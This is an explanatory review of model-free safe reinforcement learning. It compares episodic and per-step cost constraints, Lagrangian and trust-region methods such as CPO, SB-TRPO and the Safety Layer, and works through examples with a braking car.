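# State-wise, episodic and instantaneous safety constraints in model-free reinforcement learning

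## Policies, costs and the example of a braking car

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high reward. It has produced superhuman players of Go and controllers for complex robots, mostly inside simulators, where a bad action hurts nobody. Outside a simulator, some actions do harm. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that pursue a reward while keeping harm within a stated limit. A designer can limit the total harm over a whole run, the harm at each step, or the future harm from every state the agent visits.

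### States, policies and values

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, and the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, which is a single number. For a car approaching an obstacle, the state could be its distance and speed, and the action how hard it brakes. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what happens next. A policy π gives the probability of each action in every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. One policy can produce many trajectories because the starting state, the policy and the environment can all involve chance.

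The agent's aim is a policy that makes the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward twenty steps ahead is multiplied by 0.82 and one a hundred steps ahead by 0.37.

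Two further quantities describe the reward the agent can expect from a given point in a run. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onward if the agent follows π. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a, whether or not π would have chosen it, and then follows π. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the full definitions, in which discounting restarts at s, so the current step's reward has full weight however late in the run it comes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) instead discounts each reward according to its distance from the start of the run, so the same expected rewards give a smaller value at a later step.

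The action-value function obeys a recursion:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γQ(s′, a′) ]

where a′ is the action that π takes in the next state. An agent can therefore improve its estimate of Q after every step, by comparing it with the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has just reached. Model-free methods work in this way from sampled transitions alone and neither know nor estimate P. Model-based methods usually learn more efficiently, as Gu and colleagues note, but accurate models are hard to build and for many applications nobody has one. The price of doing without a model is that the agent cannot calculate in advance whether its brakes will suffice. It has to find out from samples, and some of those samples may be collisions.

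### Costs and the constrained Markov decision process

To state a safety requirement separately from the task, the designer has each step yield a cost cₜ as well as a reward. The cost is a non-negative number that records a safety violation, often 1 if the agent has done something unsafe and 0 otherwise. This is the default in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced for comparing algorithms. Because the cost is never negative, careful behaviour cannot offset a later violation.

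A Markov decision process with a reward to maximise and costs that must stay within limits is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. In its most common form the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where d is the budget. A task can carry several costs, each with a budget of its own, and a policy is admissible only if it meets them all. Ray and colleagues treat this framework as the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning, and add that it also accommodates limits of other shapes, such as a separate one for each state.

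Costs have the same form as rewards, so everything in the previous section applies to them too. The expected future cost Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted cost from the current state and action onward. A model-free agent can learn it by the same recursion, with c in place of r.

### Why a penalty in the reward is awkward

A simpler approach is to leave the process unconstrained and train on r − w·c, with a weight w that the designer fixes beforehand. OpenAI's announcement *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the problem with this approach using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. To use invented numbers, if reckless driving gains the car two extra trips a day at 10 each and causes one extra collision every ten days, it is profitable under any fine below 200. If the pay per trip doubles, that threshold rises to 400. A designer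 therefore cannot work out the right fine from the desired collision rate alone, because the fine also depends on what the agent could gain by exceeding that rate.

Ray and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can check before running the algorithm whether a given penalty weight corresponds to the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. They also give a reason to think that a threshold suits safety better than a trade-off. Once a system is safe enough, reducing the cost further brings no useful gain, and a budget can specify that point while a weight cannot.

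Experiments support this. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent had to navigate to a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. This requirement hardly interfered with the task, and every penalty weight tested produced a policy that satisfied it. When the agent also had to avoid lava, which obstructed it much more, most weights produced policies that broke a requirement or navigated badly. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that the same penalty coefficient led to drastically different behaviour in different simulated robots. It also notes that rewards grow during training, so a weight that is right at the end may outweigh the reward at the beginning and trap the agent in a poor solution.

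More tuning might solve the difficulties described so far, but in some problems no weight works. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give an example from outside reinforcement learning. The task is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit strictly between 0 and 1. The solution is the x at which sin x equals the limit. But the weighted sum cos x + w·sin x has its minimum at π/2 for every w below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for every w above 1, where the objective is at its worst. At w = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no choice of w gives the solution.

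In constrained reinforcement learning, suitable weights make the best weighted score equal the constrained optimum, but maximizing that score may still not produce the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that moves among three places. From the middle it must go left or right, and from either side it may stay or return to the middle. It has to spend at least a third of its time on each side and otherwise as much as possible in the middle. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. If fixed weights replace the requirements and the left side has the larger weight, the best policy neglects the right side altogether. If all three places have equal weight, every policy gets the same score, so maximizing the score can't distinguish the correct policy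 from the others.

Many algorithms for CMDPs use a weighted sum but adjust the weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, automatically. It rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it, so the designer sets the budget and the algorithm searches for the weight. This solves much of the tuning problem but only part of the other problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that an agent whose multipliers keep adjusting while it acts will meet its requirements in the long run. The proof does not cover the policy that remains if the multipliers stop adjusting.

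Ramirez and colleagues argue against penalties only for requirements that are not negotiable, and accept that a penalty may suit a mere preference. Constraints also depend on a well-designed cost function. If the designer forgets to assign a cost to some kind of harm, the agent can cause that harm freely and stay within budget. Ray and colleagues answer this objection by saying that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. This is a reason to combine constraints with learning from human data, but it doesn't prove that the learned costs will be right.

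### Span, certainty and the time of learning

The statement that an agent satisfies its safety constraint is incomplete without the time span over which costs are counted, whether the limit holds on average or without exception, and whether it applies while the agent is still learning. Researchers often conflate these points, partly because a single formula can determine two of them at once.

A constraint may cover a whole run, with a budget d on the total cost; a single step, with a limit ε on each cost cₜ; or everything from the agent's current state onward, with a limit δ on the expected future cost Q_c. Some papers use the same letter for different limits. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses d for both the budget of a run and the limit that applies from each starting state.

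Certainty is a separate matter. A limit in expectation averages over everything random: where the run starts, what the policy picks, how the environment responds. If a collision costs 1 and ends the run, the expected undiscounted total is simply the probability of a collision, and a budget of 0.01 permits one crash in a hundred runs. A limit with certainty (mathematicians write "almost surely", meaning with probability 1) permits none. Crossing the two spans that start from a fixed point with the two degrees of certainty gives four different constraints:

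| Span | In expectation | With certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d | c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d with probability 1 |
| Each step | E[ cₜ ] ≤ ε for every t | cₜ ≤ ε with probability 1 for every t |

Six of the seven formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues fall into these four cells. In some of them, the limit changes from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. The seventh caps the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during the run. It falls between the two columns because it covers the whole run but allows a stated chance of failure.

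Some requirements clearly belong in the bottom right-hand cell. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A limit on average cost could still allow the robot to drop the glass occasionally. They call hard limits on each step "state-wise". Ma and colleagues use the same word for limits on the expected cost from each starting state onward, which cover many steps and need to hold only on average.

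A safety limit may apply only to the final policy or to every policy the agent tries during training. A method can meet a limit on the final policy even after thousands of collisions in training. Ray and colleagues therefore report the final policy's cost separately from the average cost per step over all of training.

### The braking car

A car drives straight at a fixed obstacle. Its state consists of the distance x to the obstacle and the speed v, and its only action is to choose a deceleration between 0 and 5 m/s². This is the task with which Ma and colleagues introduce their method. The reward favours braking as little as possible, so it pulls against safety. The task is useful because the correct answer is known. A car that brakes at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds and covers v²/(2a) metres on the way. With a = 5 m/s², it can stop in time only if

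x ≥ v²/10

(The inequality is reversed in the caption to Ma and colleagues' figure but correct in their appendix.) The states that satisfy the inequality form the feasible set, the set of states from which some policy can avoid a collision forever. A model-free agent is not given the formula, but anyone assessing the agent can use it to check what the agent has learned.

Ma and colleagues give no time step for this task and constrain the distance itself. For worked examples it is convenient to use steps of 0.1 s and a cost of 1 if the car reaches the obstacle while still moving, after which the run ends; every other step costs 0. At 20 m/s the car needs 400/10 = 40 m. Suppose it has only 30 m and brakes as hard as it can from the first moment:

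| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 30.6 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Even with full braking, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s after 2 s, or twenty steps. At the start, the distance left is 10 m less than the distance the car needs to stop. This shortfall stays at 10 m because full braking reduces both distances by the same amount, while gentler braking makes it grow. The cost is 0 at each step until the collision, when c₂₀ = 1.

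These figures depend on the brakes as well as the road. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tutorial, uses the same task with a braking limit of 10 m/s². At that limit, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs only 20 m to stop, so from 30 m it stops with 10 m to spare. The task is still used to test newer algorithms. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compares the boundary its method learns with the one given by maximum braking, and tests its policies from 15 starting states.

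A cost of 0 or 1 does not distinguish a near miss from passing at a safe distance. Some methods therefore describe safety with a constraint function h(s), which is at most 0 when the state is safe and positive when it is not. For the car, one possible choice is h(s) = −x, which is −30 at a distance of 30 m, −1 at 1 m, and positive if the car is past the obstacle's near face.

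## Episodic constraints on total cost

The usual CMDP constraint, J_c(π) ≤ d, is an episodic constraint: it sets one budget for the discounted total cost of a run. If every run lasts exactly H steps, the total stays finite without discounting, and the constraint can instead be

E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H ] ≤ d

The same limit d means different things for discounted and undiscounted totals. Suppose an agent spends 25 of its 1,000 steps in unsafe states, spread evenly over the run. Its undiscounted total is 25, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted total is only about 2.5. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) limits the discounted total, while *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) limits the undiscounted cost of 1,000-step runs. A limit is therefore hard to interpret without the discount factor and the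 length of the run.

### A single multiplier

The episodic constraint became the default largely because cost adds up over a run in the same way as reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out. If both use the same discount factor, then for any fixed λ

J(π) − λJ_c(π) = E[ (r₀ − λc₀) + γ(r₁ − λc₁) + … ]

The right-hand side is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective with reward r − λc, so any existing algorithm can maximize it. The task needs only one λ, however many states and steps it has.

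It remains to find the right λ. The usual way is to form the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d )

and look for the policy that maximizes it and the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes it. When the cost is over budget, a larger λ makes L smaller. When the cost is under budget, L is smallest at λ = 0. A primal-dual algorithm alternates between the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable):

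1. The agent runs its current policy several times and records rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm averages the total costs of these runs to estimate J_c.
3. It replaces λ with max(0, λ + K(J_c − d)), where K is a learning rate.
4. It improves the policy by one step of ordinary reinforcement learning on r − λc and returns to step 1.

Stooke and colleagues also divide the objective by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier would otherwise change the policy too much. They learn separate value functions for reward and cost, since an estimate of the combined r − λc would become outdated whenever λ changed.

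For example, if the budget is 25, K = 0.01 and λ starts at 0, average costs of 65, 45, 25 and 15 in four successive rounds give λ values of 0.40, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50. The penalty is at its maximum when the cost has fallen to the budget, and it is still large when the cost is well below it. The policy becomes too cautious, λ slowly falls, and the cost rises above the budget again. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or an overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Proofs that the method converges assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

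### Constrained Policy Optimization and e-COP

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, tries to keep every intermediate policy within budget. At each update it considers only policies close to the current one, a neighbourhood known as the trust region. From runs of the current policy it estimates how reward and cost would change within that region, and it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d. It calculates the multiplier afresh each time instead of carrying it over. If no policy in the region appears to meet the budget, CPO makes a recovery step, which reduces cost and ignores reward. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update from a policy within budget gives

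J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2κ) · γA / (1 − γ)²

where κ is the size of the trust region and A is the largest change in expected future cost, at any state, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy resumes. This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 times A. Costs of 0 and 1 can never add up to a discounted total above 100, so once A exceeds about 0.07 the bound says nothing.

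In practice CPO did better than the bound suggests. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The primal-dual method kept the cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then spiked before the multiplier had adjusted, whereas CPO held it near the limit. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but lost much of the reward. In most of these experiments, both methods constrained a modified cost that included the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. A learned model predicted that probability, so the experiments were not purely model-free. CPO's advantage over primal-dual methods did not hold in Ray and colleagues' later comparison on Safety Gym, where, as Stooke and colleagues point out, simple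 Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better.

Both methods normally learn one policy for all time steps. For discounted problems this loses nothing under mild conditions, but when a run has a fixed length the best action can depend on how many steps remain. A detour that takes ten steps to pay off is not worth starting with five steps left. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, therefore learn a separate policy for each step of the run and limit the undiscounted total. (They use "episodic" to mean that runs have a fixed length, which is narrower than its meaning here.) Their algorithm works backward from the last step and starts each step's policy from that of the step after it. Its multiplier follows the primal-dual rule, but the penalty has an additional quadratic part:

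(b/2) · max(0, predicted cost − d + λ/b)²

With λ = 2 and b = 5, this penalty begins when the predicted cost is 0.4 below the budget, so the policy does not change abruptly at the limit. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that, for large enough b and λ, the penalty does not change the solutions of each update.

e-COP was tested on eight simulated tasks with episodes of 200 steps and cost limits between 10 and 75. Its average cost was within the limit on all eight, and on five of them it earned the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit. CPO earned more reward than e-COP on three tasks but exceeded the limit on all three; on one, its average cost was 35.1 against a limit of 25. The averages come from only five training runs, and some are uncertain. On the Grid task, where the limit was 75, e-COP's average cost was 71.3 with a 95% confidence interval of ±26.9, so the true average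 may well be over the limit.

### Three averages in one formula

The episodic constraint averages cost over time, random runs and starting states. Achiam and colleagues rewrite J_c as the average cost of a step divided by 1 − γ, where the average covers all three and gives earlier steps more weight. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint and still incur high costs at some steps, in some runs or from some starting states.

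Over time, an undiscounted total of 25 in 1,000 steps may mean one unsafe step in every forty or 25 in a row. Over starting states, a policy can overspend from difficult positions if it saves enough from easy ones. The average over runs can hide the most, as measurements in *Saute RL* (2022) show. In these experiments a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and the table gives the distribution of cost per run during training:

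| Method | Average cost | Exceeded in at most 10% of runs | Exceeded in at most 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Primal-dual (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| Primal-dual with PID control | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The CVaR method, which penalizes the worst runs more heavily, looks almost perfect on average. At least 90% of its runs have zero cost, but the worst 1% have a cost of 39 or more. PID control, a refinement of the multiplier update, has a lower average cost than the plain primal-dual method but higher costs in its worst runs. An episodic constraint on average cost alone would therefore favor PID control, even though the primal-dual method is better for anyone mainly concerned with the worst runs. Sauté, which aims to keep every run within its budget, has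 by far the smallest tail.

### A certain collision within budget

Discounting weakens the constraint further. Suppose the braking car starts 990 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It holds its speed for 480 steps of 0.1 s, which brings it to 30 m, and only then brakes as hard as it can. As it needs 40 m to stop, it hits the obstacle at step 500 on every run. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

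so this policy satisfies a budget of 0.01, although it always crashes and could easily have stopped. The same is true of any single collision from step 459 onward, about 46 seconds into the run. A collision at step 400 satisfies the budget as long as it happens in no more than 55% of runs. If the car had started at 30 m, the collision would have come at step 20 and added 0.82, far above the limit.

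A larger discount factor gives late collisions more weight. With γ = 0.999, a collision at step 500 counts for 0.61 of its full cost. In a run of fixed length, the designer can drop discounting so that the collision counts in full. A budget of exactly zero would rule out the collision for any positive γ, because discounting never reduces a positive cost to zero. But the algorithm then has to learn under the smallest possible budget.

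### Budgets near zero

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2023) argues that episodic methods fail when the cost budget d is close to 0, because the agent often either stops improving or ends up with a cost clearly above zero. An agent can easily exceed such a small budget over thousands of steps, and the total cost doesn't show which action was at fault.

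The second part of this argument needs qualification, because most of these algorithms also estimate how each action changes the expected future cost, which attributes cost to individual actions. When the budget is near zero, however, they have very few violations to learn from. An undiscounted budget of 0.1 over 1,000 steps allows one unsafe step in every 10,000. If each update uses 20,000 steps, a policy exactly on budget will produce two unsafe steps per update on average. If these occur independently, about one update in seven will contain none, and the algorithm will have no evidence of which actions were dangerous.

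One response is to make the multiplier react faster. Stooke and colleagues observe that the primal-dual rule is what control engineers call integral control, since λ is in effect a running sum of past excesses. They add a proportional term, which responds to the present excess, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost since the last update:

λ = max( 0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_c − previous J_c) )

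Here I is the running sum, which never falls below zero, and K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed weights. In the earlier example, where the cost went 65, 45, 25, 15, setting K_P = K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0 gives multipliers of 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The penalty is therefore strong early on and already falling when the cost reaches the budget. In the experiments, proportional control removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of learning rates and kept rewards high. The derivative term prevented overshoot on a difficult task for a four-legged robot.

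These results do not settle the objection, because the cost limits that Stooke and colleagues report range from 25 to 200 per run. They show that PID control can hold a moderate budget steadily, though *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary primal-dual method after considerable tuning. When d = 0, the excess J_c − d cannot be negative, so the integral term's running sum I never decreases, and every violation during training permanently adds to the penalty. The proportional and derivative terms can fall again, but λ cannot drop below K_I·I.

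In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) seek a policy that never incurs a cost. They express this as an episodic constraint with a budget of d = 0, which is equivalent because costs are never negative. They apply this requirement to the final policy and assume that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no harm.

They first explain that CPO does poorly here because, early in training, usually no nearby policy has zero cost, so CPO keeps making recovery steps that ignore the reward. In their two-state example, the agent can choose to enter the second state from the first. In the second state, one action safely earns a reward and another may incur a cost. The best policy always enters and then takes the safe action. But as long as the agent might take the unsafe action, entering more often raises the expected cost, so CPO never makes entry more likely. If the agent initially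 enters with probability 0.1, it can never obtain more than a tenth of the available reward.

SB-TRPO asks for less at each update. It estimates the lowest cost c* that any policy in the trust region could achieve, and then maximizes reward subject to

J_c(new policy) ≤ J_c(current policy) − β( J_c(current policy) − c* )

The safety bias β is above 0 and at most 1, and the experiments use 0.75. At that value, if the current cost is 8 and the lowest achievable cost is 6, the new policy's cost must be at most 6.5, and the update maximizes reward within that limit. Setting β = 1 gives CPO. In practice, the algorithm calculates one step that is best for reward and one that is best for cost, then mixes them, using as little of the cost step as the inequality allows. Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact update converges to the lowest possible cost and, for β below 1, to the highest reward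 compatible with that cost. The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, which excludes the robot tasks in their experiments.

Those experiments compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. All the algorithms were set to a cost limit of 0, and a run counted as safe only if it had no violations. Two of the tasks show the range of results. In Car Circle, a simulated car has to drive in a circle without leaving a safe zone, and in Point Goal, a simple robot has to reach goals among many hazards.

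| Method | Car Circle: reward | Cost | Safe runs | Point Goal: reward | Cost | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 18 | 81% | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 22 | 86% | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| PID control | 1.3 | 27 | 91% | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO is as safe as CPO and earns almost eight times the reward. The directions of the updates fit Wagner and colleagues' explanation. Most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the direction of increasing reward or pointed away from it, which suggests that CPO spent much of its training in recovery. Most of SB-TRPO's updates were within 60 to 70 degrees of that direction.

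No method comes close to zero cost on Point Goal. CPO is the safest of the five, but its reward is negative. SB-TRPO makes progress on the task but violates the constraint in about a third of its runs. Its average cost over all runs is 18, so the unsafe runs must average about 56. Across the seven tasks, at least 98% of SB-TRPO's runs were safe on three, and between 66% and 79% were safe on the other four. It therefore offers a better compromise between safety and reward under a zero budget, but it does not meet that budget on the harder tasks.

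The results also support part of what Zhang and colleagues say about small budgets. Wagner and colleagues report that the amount of violation an agent needs to make progress ranges from well below 1 on the easy tasks to about 17 on the hardest. When the limit was raised to 15, the other algorithms used up the allowance on the easier tasks without gaining much more reward. On the harder tasks, they gained a modest amount of reward but became clearly less safe.

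SB-TRPO also has a parameter to set, β. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 produced safer policies with less reward, in a nearly linear trade-off. In theory, every β below 1 leads to the same final reward, so the practical algorithm evidently does not reach the limit the theorem describes. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which affect all the methods they tested. They recommend adding separate safeguards when the policy is deployed.

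## Instantaneous constraints on the cost of each step

An instantaneous constraint limits the cost of every step, so an agent cannot make up for a dangerous step with many safe ones. Researchers write this limit in several ways that look alike but permit different policies.

### What the limit averages over

Zhang and colleagues limit the expected cost given the current state:

E[ cₜ | sₜ ] ≤ ε for every t

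Once the agent is in state sₜ, all that remains to average over is its choice of action and any chance in the outcome. The survey by Wachi and colleagues has a looser version,

E[ cₜ ] ≤ εₜ for every t

in which the average also covers all the states that the agent might have reached by step t. The strictest version does without averages:

cₜ ≤ ε with probability 1 for every t

The survey lists this constraint twice, with a fixed limit and with a limit εₜ that changes over time. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a further form, P(cₜ > η) ≤ ε, which caps the probability that the cost of a step exceeds a threshold η. If every cost is 0 or 1 and η lies between them, this probability equals the expected cost. If costs vary in size, as the force of a contact does, the cap limits how often the cost exceeds η but not by how much.

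A small example shows how much these versions differ. At step 10, a warehouse robot is in an open aisle in 99% of runs and at the top of a staircase in the other 1%. An accident costs 1, and the limit is 0.01.

| Policy | Expected cost over all states | Expected cost at the staircase | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in the aisle, falls at the staircase 80% of the time | 0.008 | 0.8 | 1 |
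| Has an accident 0.5% of the time in either place | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Never has an accident | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A limit on the average over all states permits all three policies, including the one that usually falls down the stairs, because the robot is at the staircase so rarely that its safe steps in the aisle keep the average low. A limit given the state applies to the staircase separately and so rules this policy out, but it still permits an occasional accident in any state. Only a limit that must hold with certainty rules out every policy except the third.

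Tightening the limit on the overall average to 0.001 would exclude the first policy, but not if the robot reached the staircase in only 0.1% of runs. To choose the right limit, the designer would have to know how often the agent reaches each dangerous state, which changes with the policy.

### A total budget as a limit on the next step

A limit that changes over time can represent more than a series of speed limits. Suppose the total cost of a run must never exceed a budget d. Before each step, the agent can work out how much of the budget is left and treat that as the limit on the step's cost. With discounting, the remaining budget is

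b₀ = d, bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ)/γ

The survey proves that a run stays within its total budget exactly when cₜ ≤ bₜ at every step. If the budget is 3 and γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at the first step leaves 2/0.99 ≈ 2.02 for the next step. The remaining 2 is divided by γ because later costs count for less.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) argues that instantaneous constraints are easier to work with because one step's cost is easier to estimate than a trajectory's total cost. But converting a constraint on total cost into an instantaneous one does not tell the agent how to distribute its budget across steps. An agent that uses up its budget early may reach a state where every action has a positive cost and so violates the constraint.

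### The Safety Layer

With a limit on each step, an agent can check an action before taking it and choose another if the predicted cost is too high. An agent with a handful of possible actions can check them all, but it cannot check every value of a continuous action such as a steering angle or motor force. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) therefore calculate the nearest action that passes. Their Safety Layer sits between the policy and the environment and works with any algorithm for continuous actions. They had in mind systems like datacentre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below their thresholds during and after training. They call their constraint state-wise, meaning that it limits every step without exception.

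The layer has to predict how an action will change the limited quantity z, for example a temperature. Its model is linear in the action:

z(s′) ≈ z(s) + g(s)·a

A neural network takes the state and outputs g(s), which contains one coefficient for each component of the action. Before reinforcement learning begins, Dalal and colleagues record 1,000 episodes of random actions and train this network to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and observed z. Ten hidden neurons were enough for all their tasks. The Safety Layer learns how one quantity changes over one step, so it is not strictly model-free, but the policy it corrects can be.

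When the agent repeated a single random action throughout each episode, the network predicted z more accurately than when the agent drew a new action at every step, but the resulting layer performed worse. Dalal and colleagues conclude that varied data matters more than a low prediction error.

If the policy proposes the action a₀ and the limit is Z, the layer solves

minimize ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to z(s) + g(s)·a ≤ Z

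This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Solving one usually takes an iterative algorithm, but when only one constraint is active there is a formula. The shortest change that lowers the predicted z is a move in the direction opposite to g(s), so the solution has the form

a = a₀ − λg(s)

If a₀ already passes, λ is 0. Otherwise the corrected action should only just meet the limit, and substituting it into z(s) + g(s)·a = Z gives

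λ = ( z(s) + g(s)·a₀ − Z ) / ( g(s)·g(s) )

The numerator is the predicted excess. As in the episodic methods, λ is a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer recalculates it in every state instead of adjusting one value throughout training.

For example, suppose the temperature is 24 °C, the limit is 25 °C, and the action sets a server load and a fan speed. The coefficients are 1 for the load and −0.5 for the fan, and the policy proposes a load of 2 and a fan speed of 1. The predicted temperature is 24 + 2 − 0.5 = 25.5 °C, which is 0.5 °C above the limit. So λ = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and the layer lowers the load to 1.6 and raises the fan speed to 1.2, which brings the predicted temperature down to 25 °C. The load changes twice as much as the fan speed because each unit of load has twice the effect on temperature.

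When there are several limits, the layer calculates λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This is reasonable for an agent that avoids walls, since one wall is usually the nearest, and Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners. But if two limits are active at once, correcting for one may not satisfy the other. The agent then needs a full solver or a combined model of both limits.

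The linear model has no constant term, so it predicts that z will not change when a = 0. That is true of a ball whose velocity is the action, but a coasting car gets closer to an obstacle without any action. The correction also does not account for actuator limits. A car 1.5 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 20 m/s would have to brake at 100 m/s² just to stay clear for the next 0.1 s, which is twenty times what the brakes in the running example can do.

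Dalal and colleagues accept that correcting a single step may not be enough in general, because some actions have long-term effects, but they expect it to work in many physical systems if the limit leaves some slack for inertia. In their experiments, the layer began correcting a ball when it was 0.1 from the edge of a box one unit wide, and a spaceship when it was 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of the same width. With such margins, the layer prevented every violation in four simulated tasks.

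### Masking forbidden actions

Some designers can state in advance which actions an agent must not take. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call this an explicit constraint, which a program can check directly, whereas an implicit one requires a learned function such as the Safety Layer's model. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rule that marks each action in each state as allowed or forbidden. A learner proposes actions freely, and a module called the Guardian replaces any forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. Only the action the agent carries out enters the new training data.

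The learner's value estimates must also exclude forbidden actions. The recursion for Q includes the value of the next action, and if that action is forbidden, the agent may learn to seek states whose estimated value it can never obtain. Cai and colleagues therefore set the probability of every forbidden next action to zero and rescale the rest. If three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is forbidden, the update uses 0, 0.6 and 0.4. They prove that the estimates converge to a single solution when the update always uses the best allowed next action.

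They also tested an agent that had the same restriction on its actions but used ordinary value updates. On Atari games, its score collapsed partway through training, although it went about as long before its first violation as the full method did. In another comparison, restricting the actions without changing the updates gave lower scores than the full method on all six games tested, and lower scores than using no Guardian on two of them. The agents in this second comparison learned from recorded play, which makes value estimates for unfamiliar actions especially unreliable, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary training.

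The convergence proof assumes that every state has at least one allowed action. If the rule forbids only actions that lead to a collision at the next step, a fast car close to an obstacle may have no allowed action.

### No cost until the collision

Suppose the braking car is 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and a check predicts the next step perfectly. In 0.1 s the car covers 2 m if it coasts and 1.975 m if it brakes fully. Either way it ends up about 28 m from the obstacle and the cost is 0, so the check allows every action. Since braking less earns more reward, the car coasts. After 14 steps it is 2 m away, and the check rules out coasting for the first time. Full braking leaves the car 2.5 cm from the obstacle at 19.5 m/s, and at the next step the check rejects every action.

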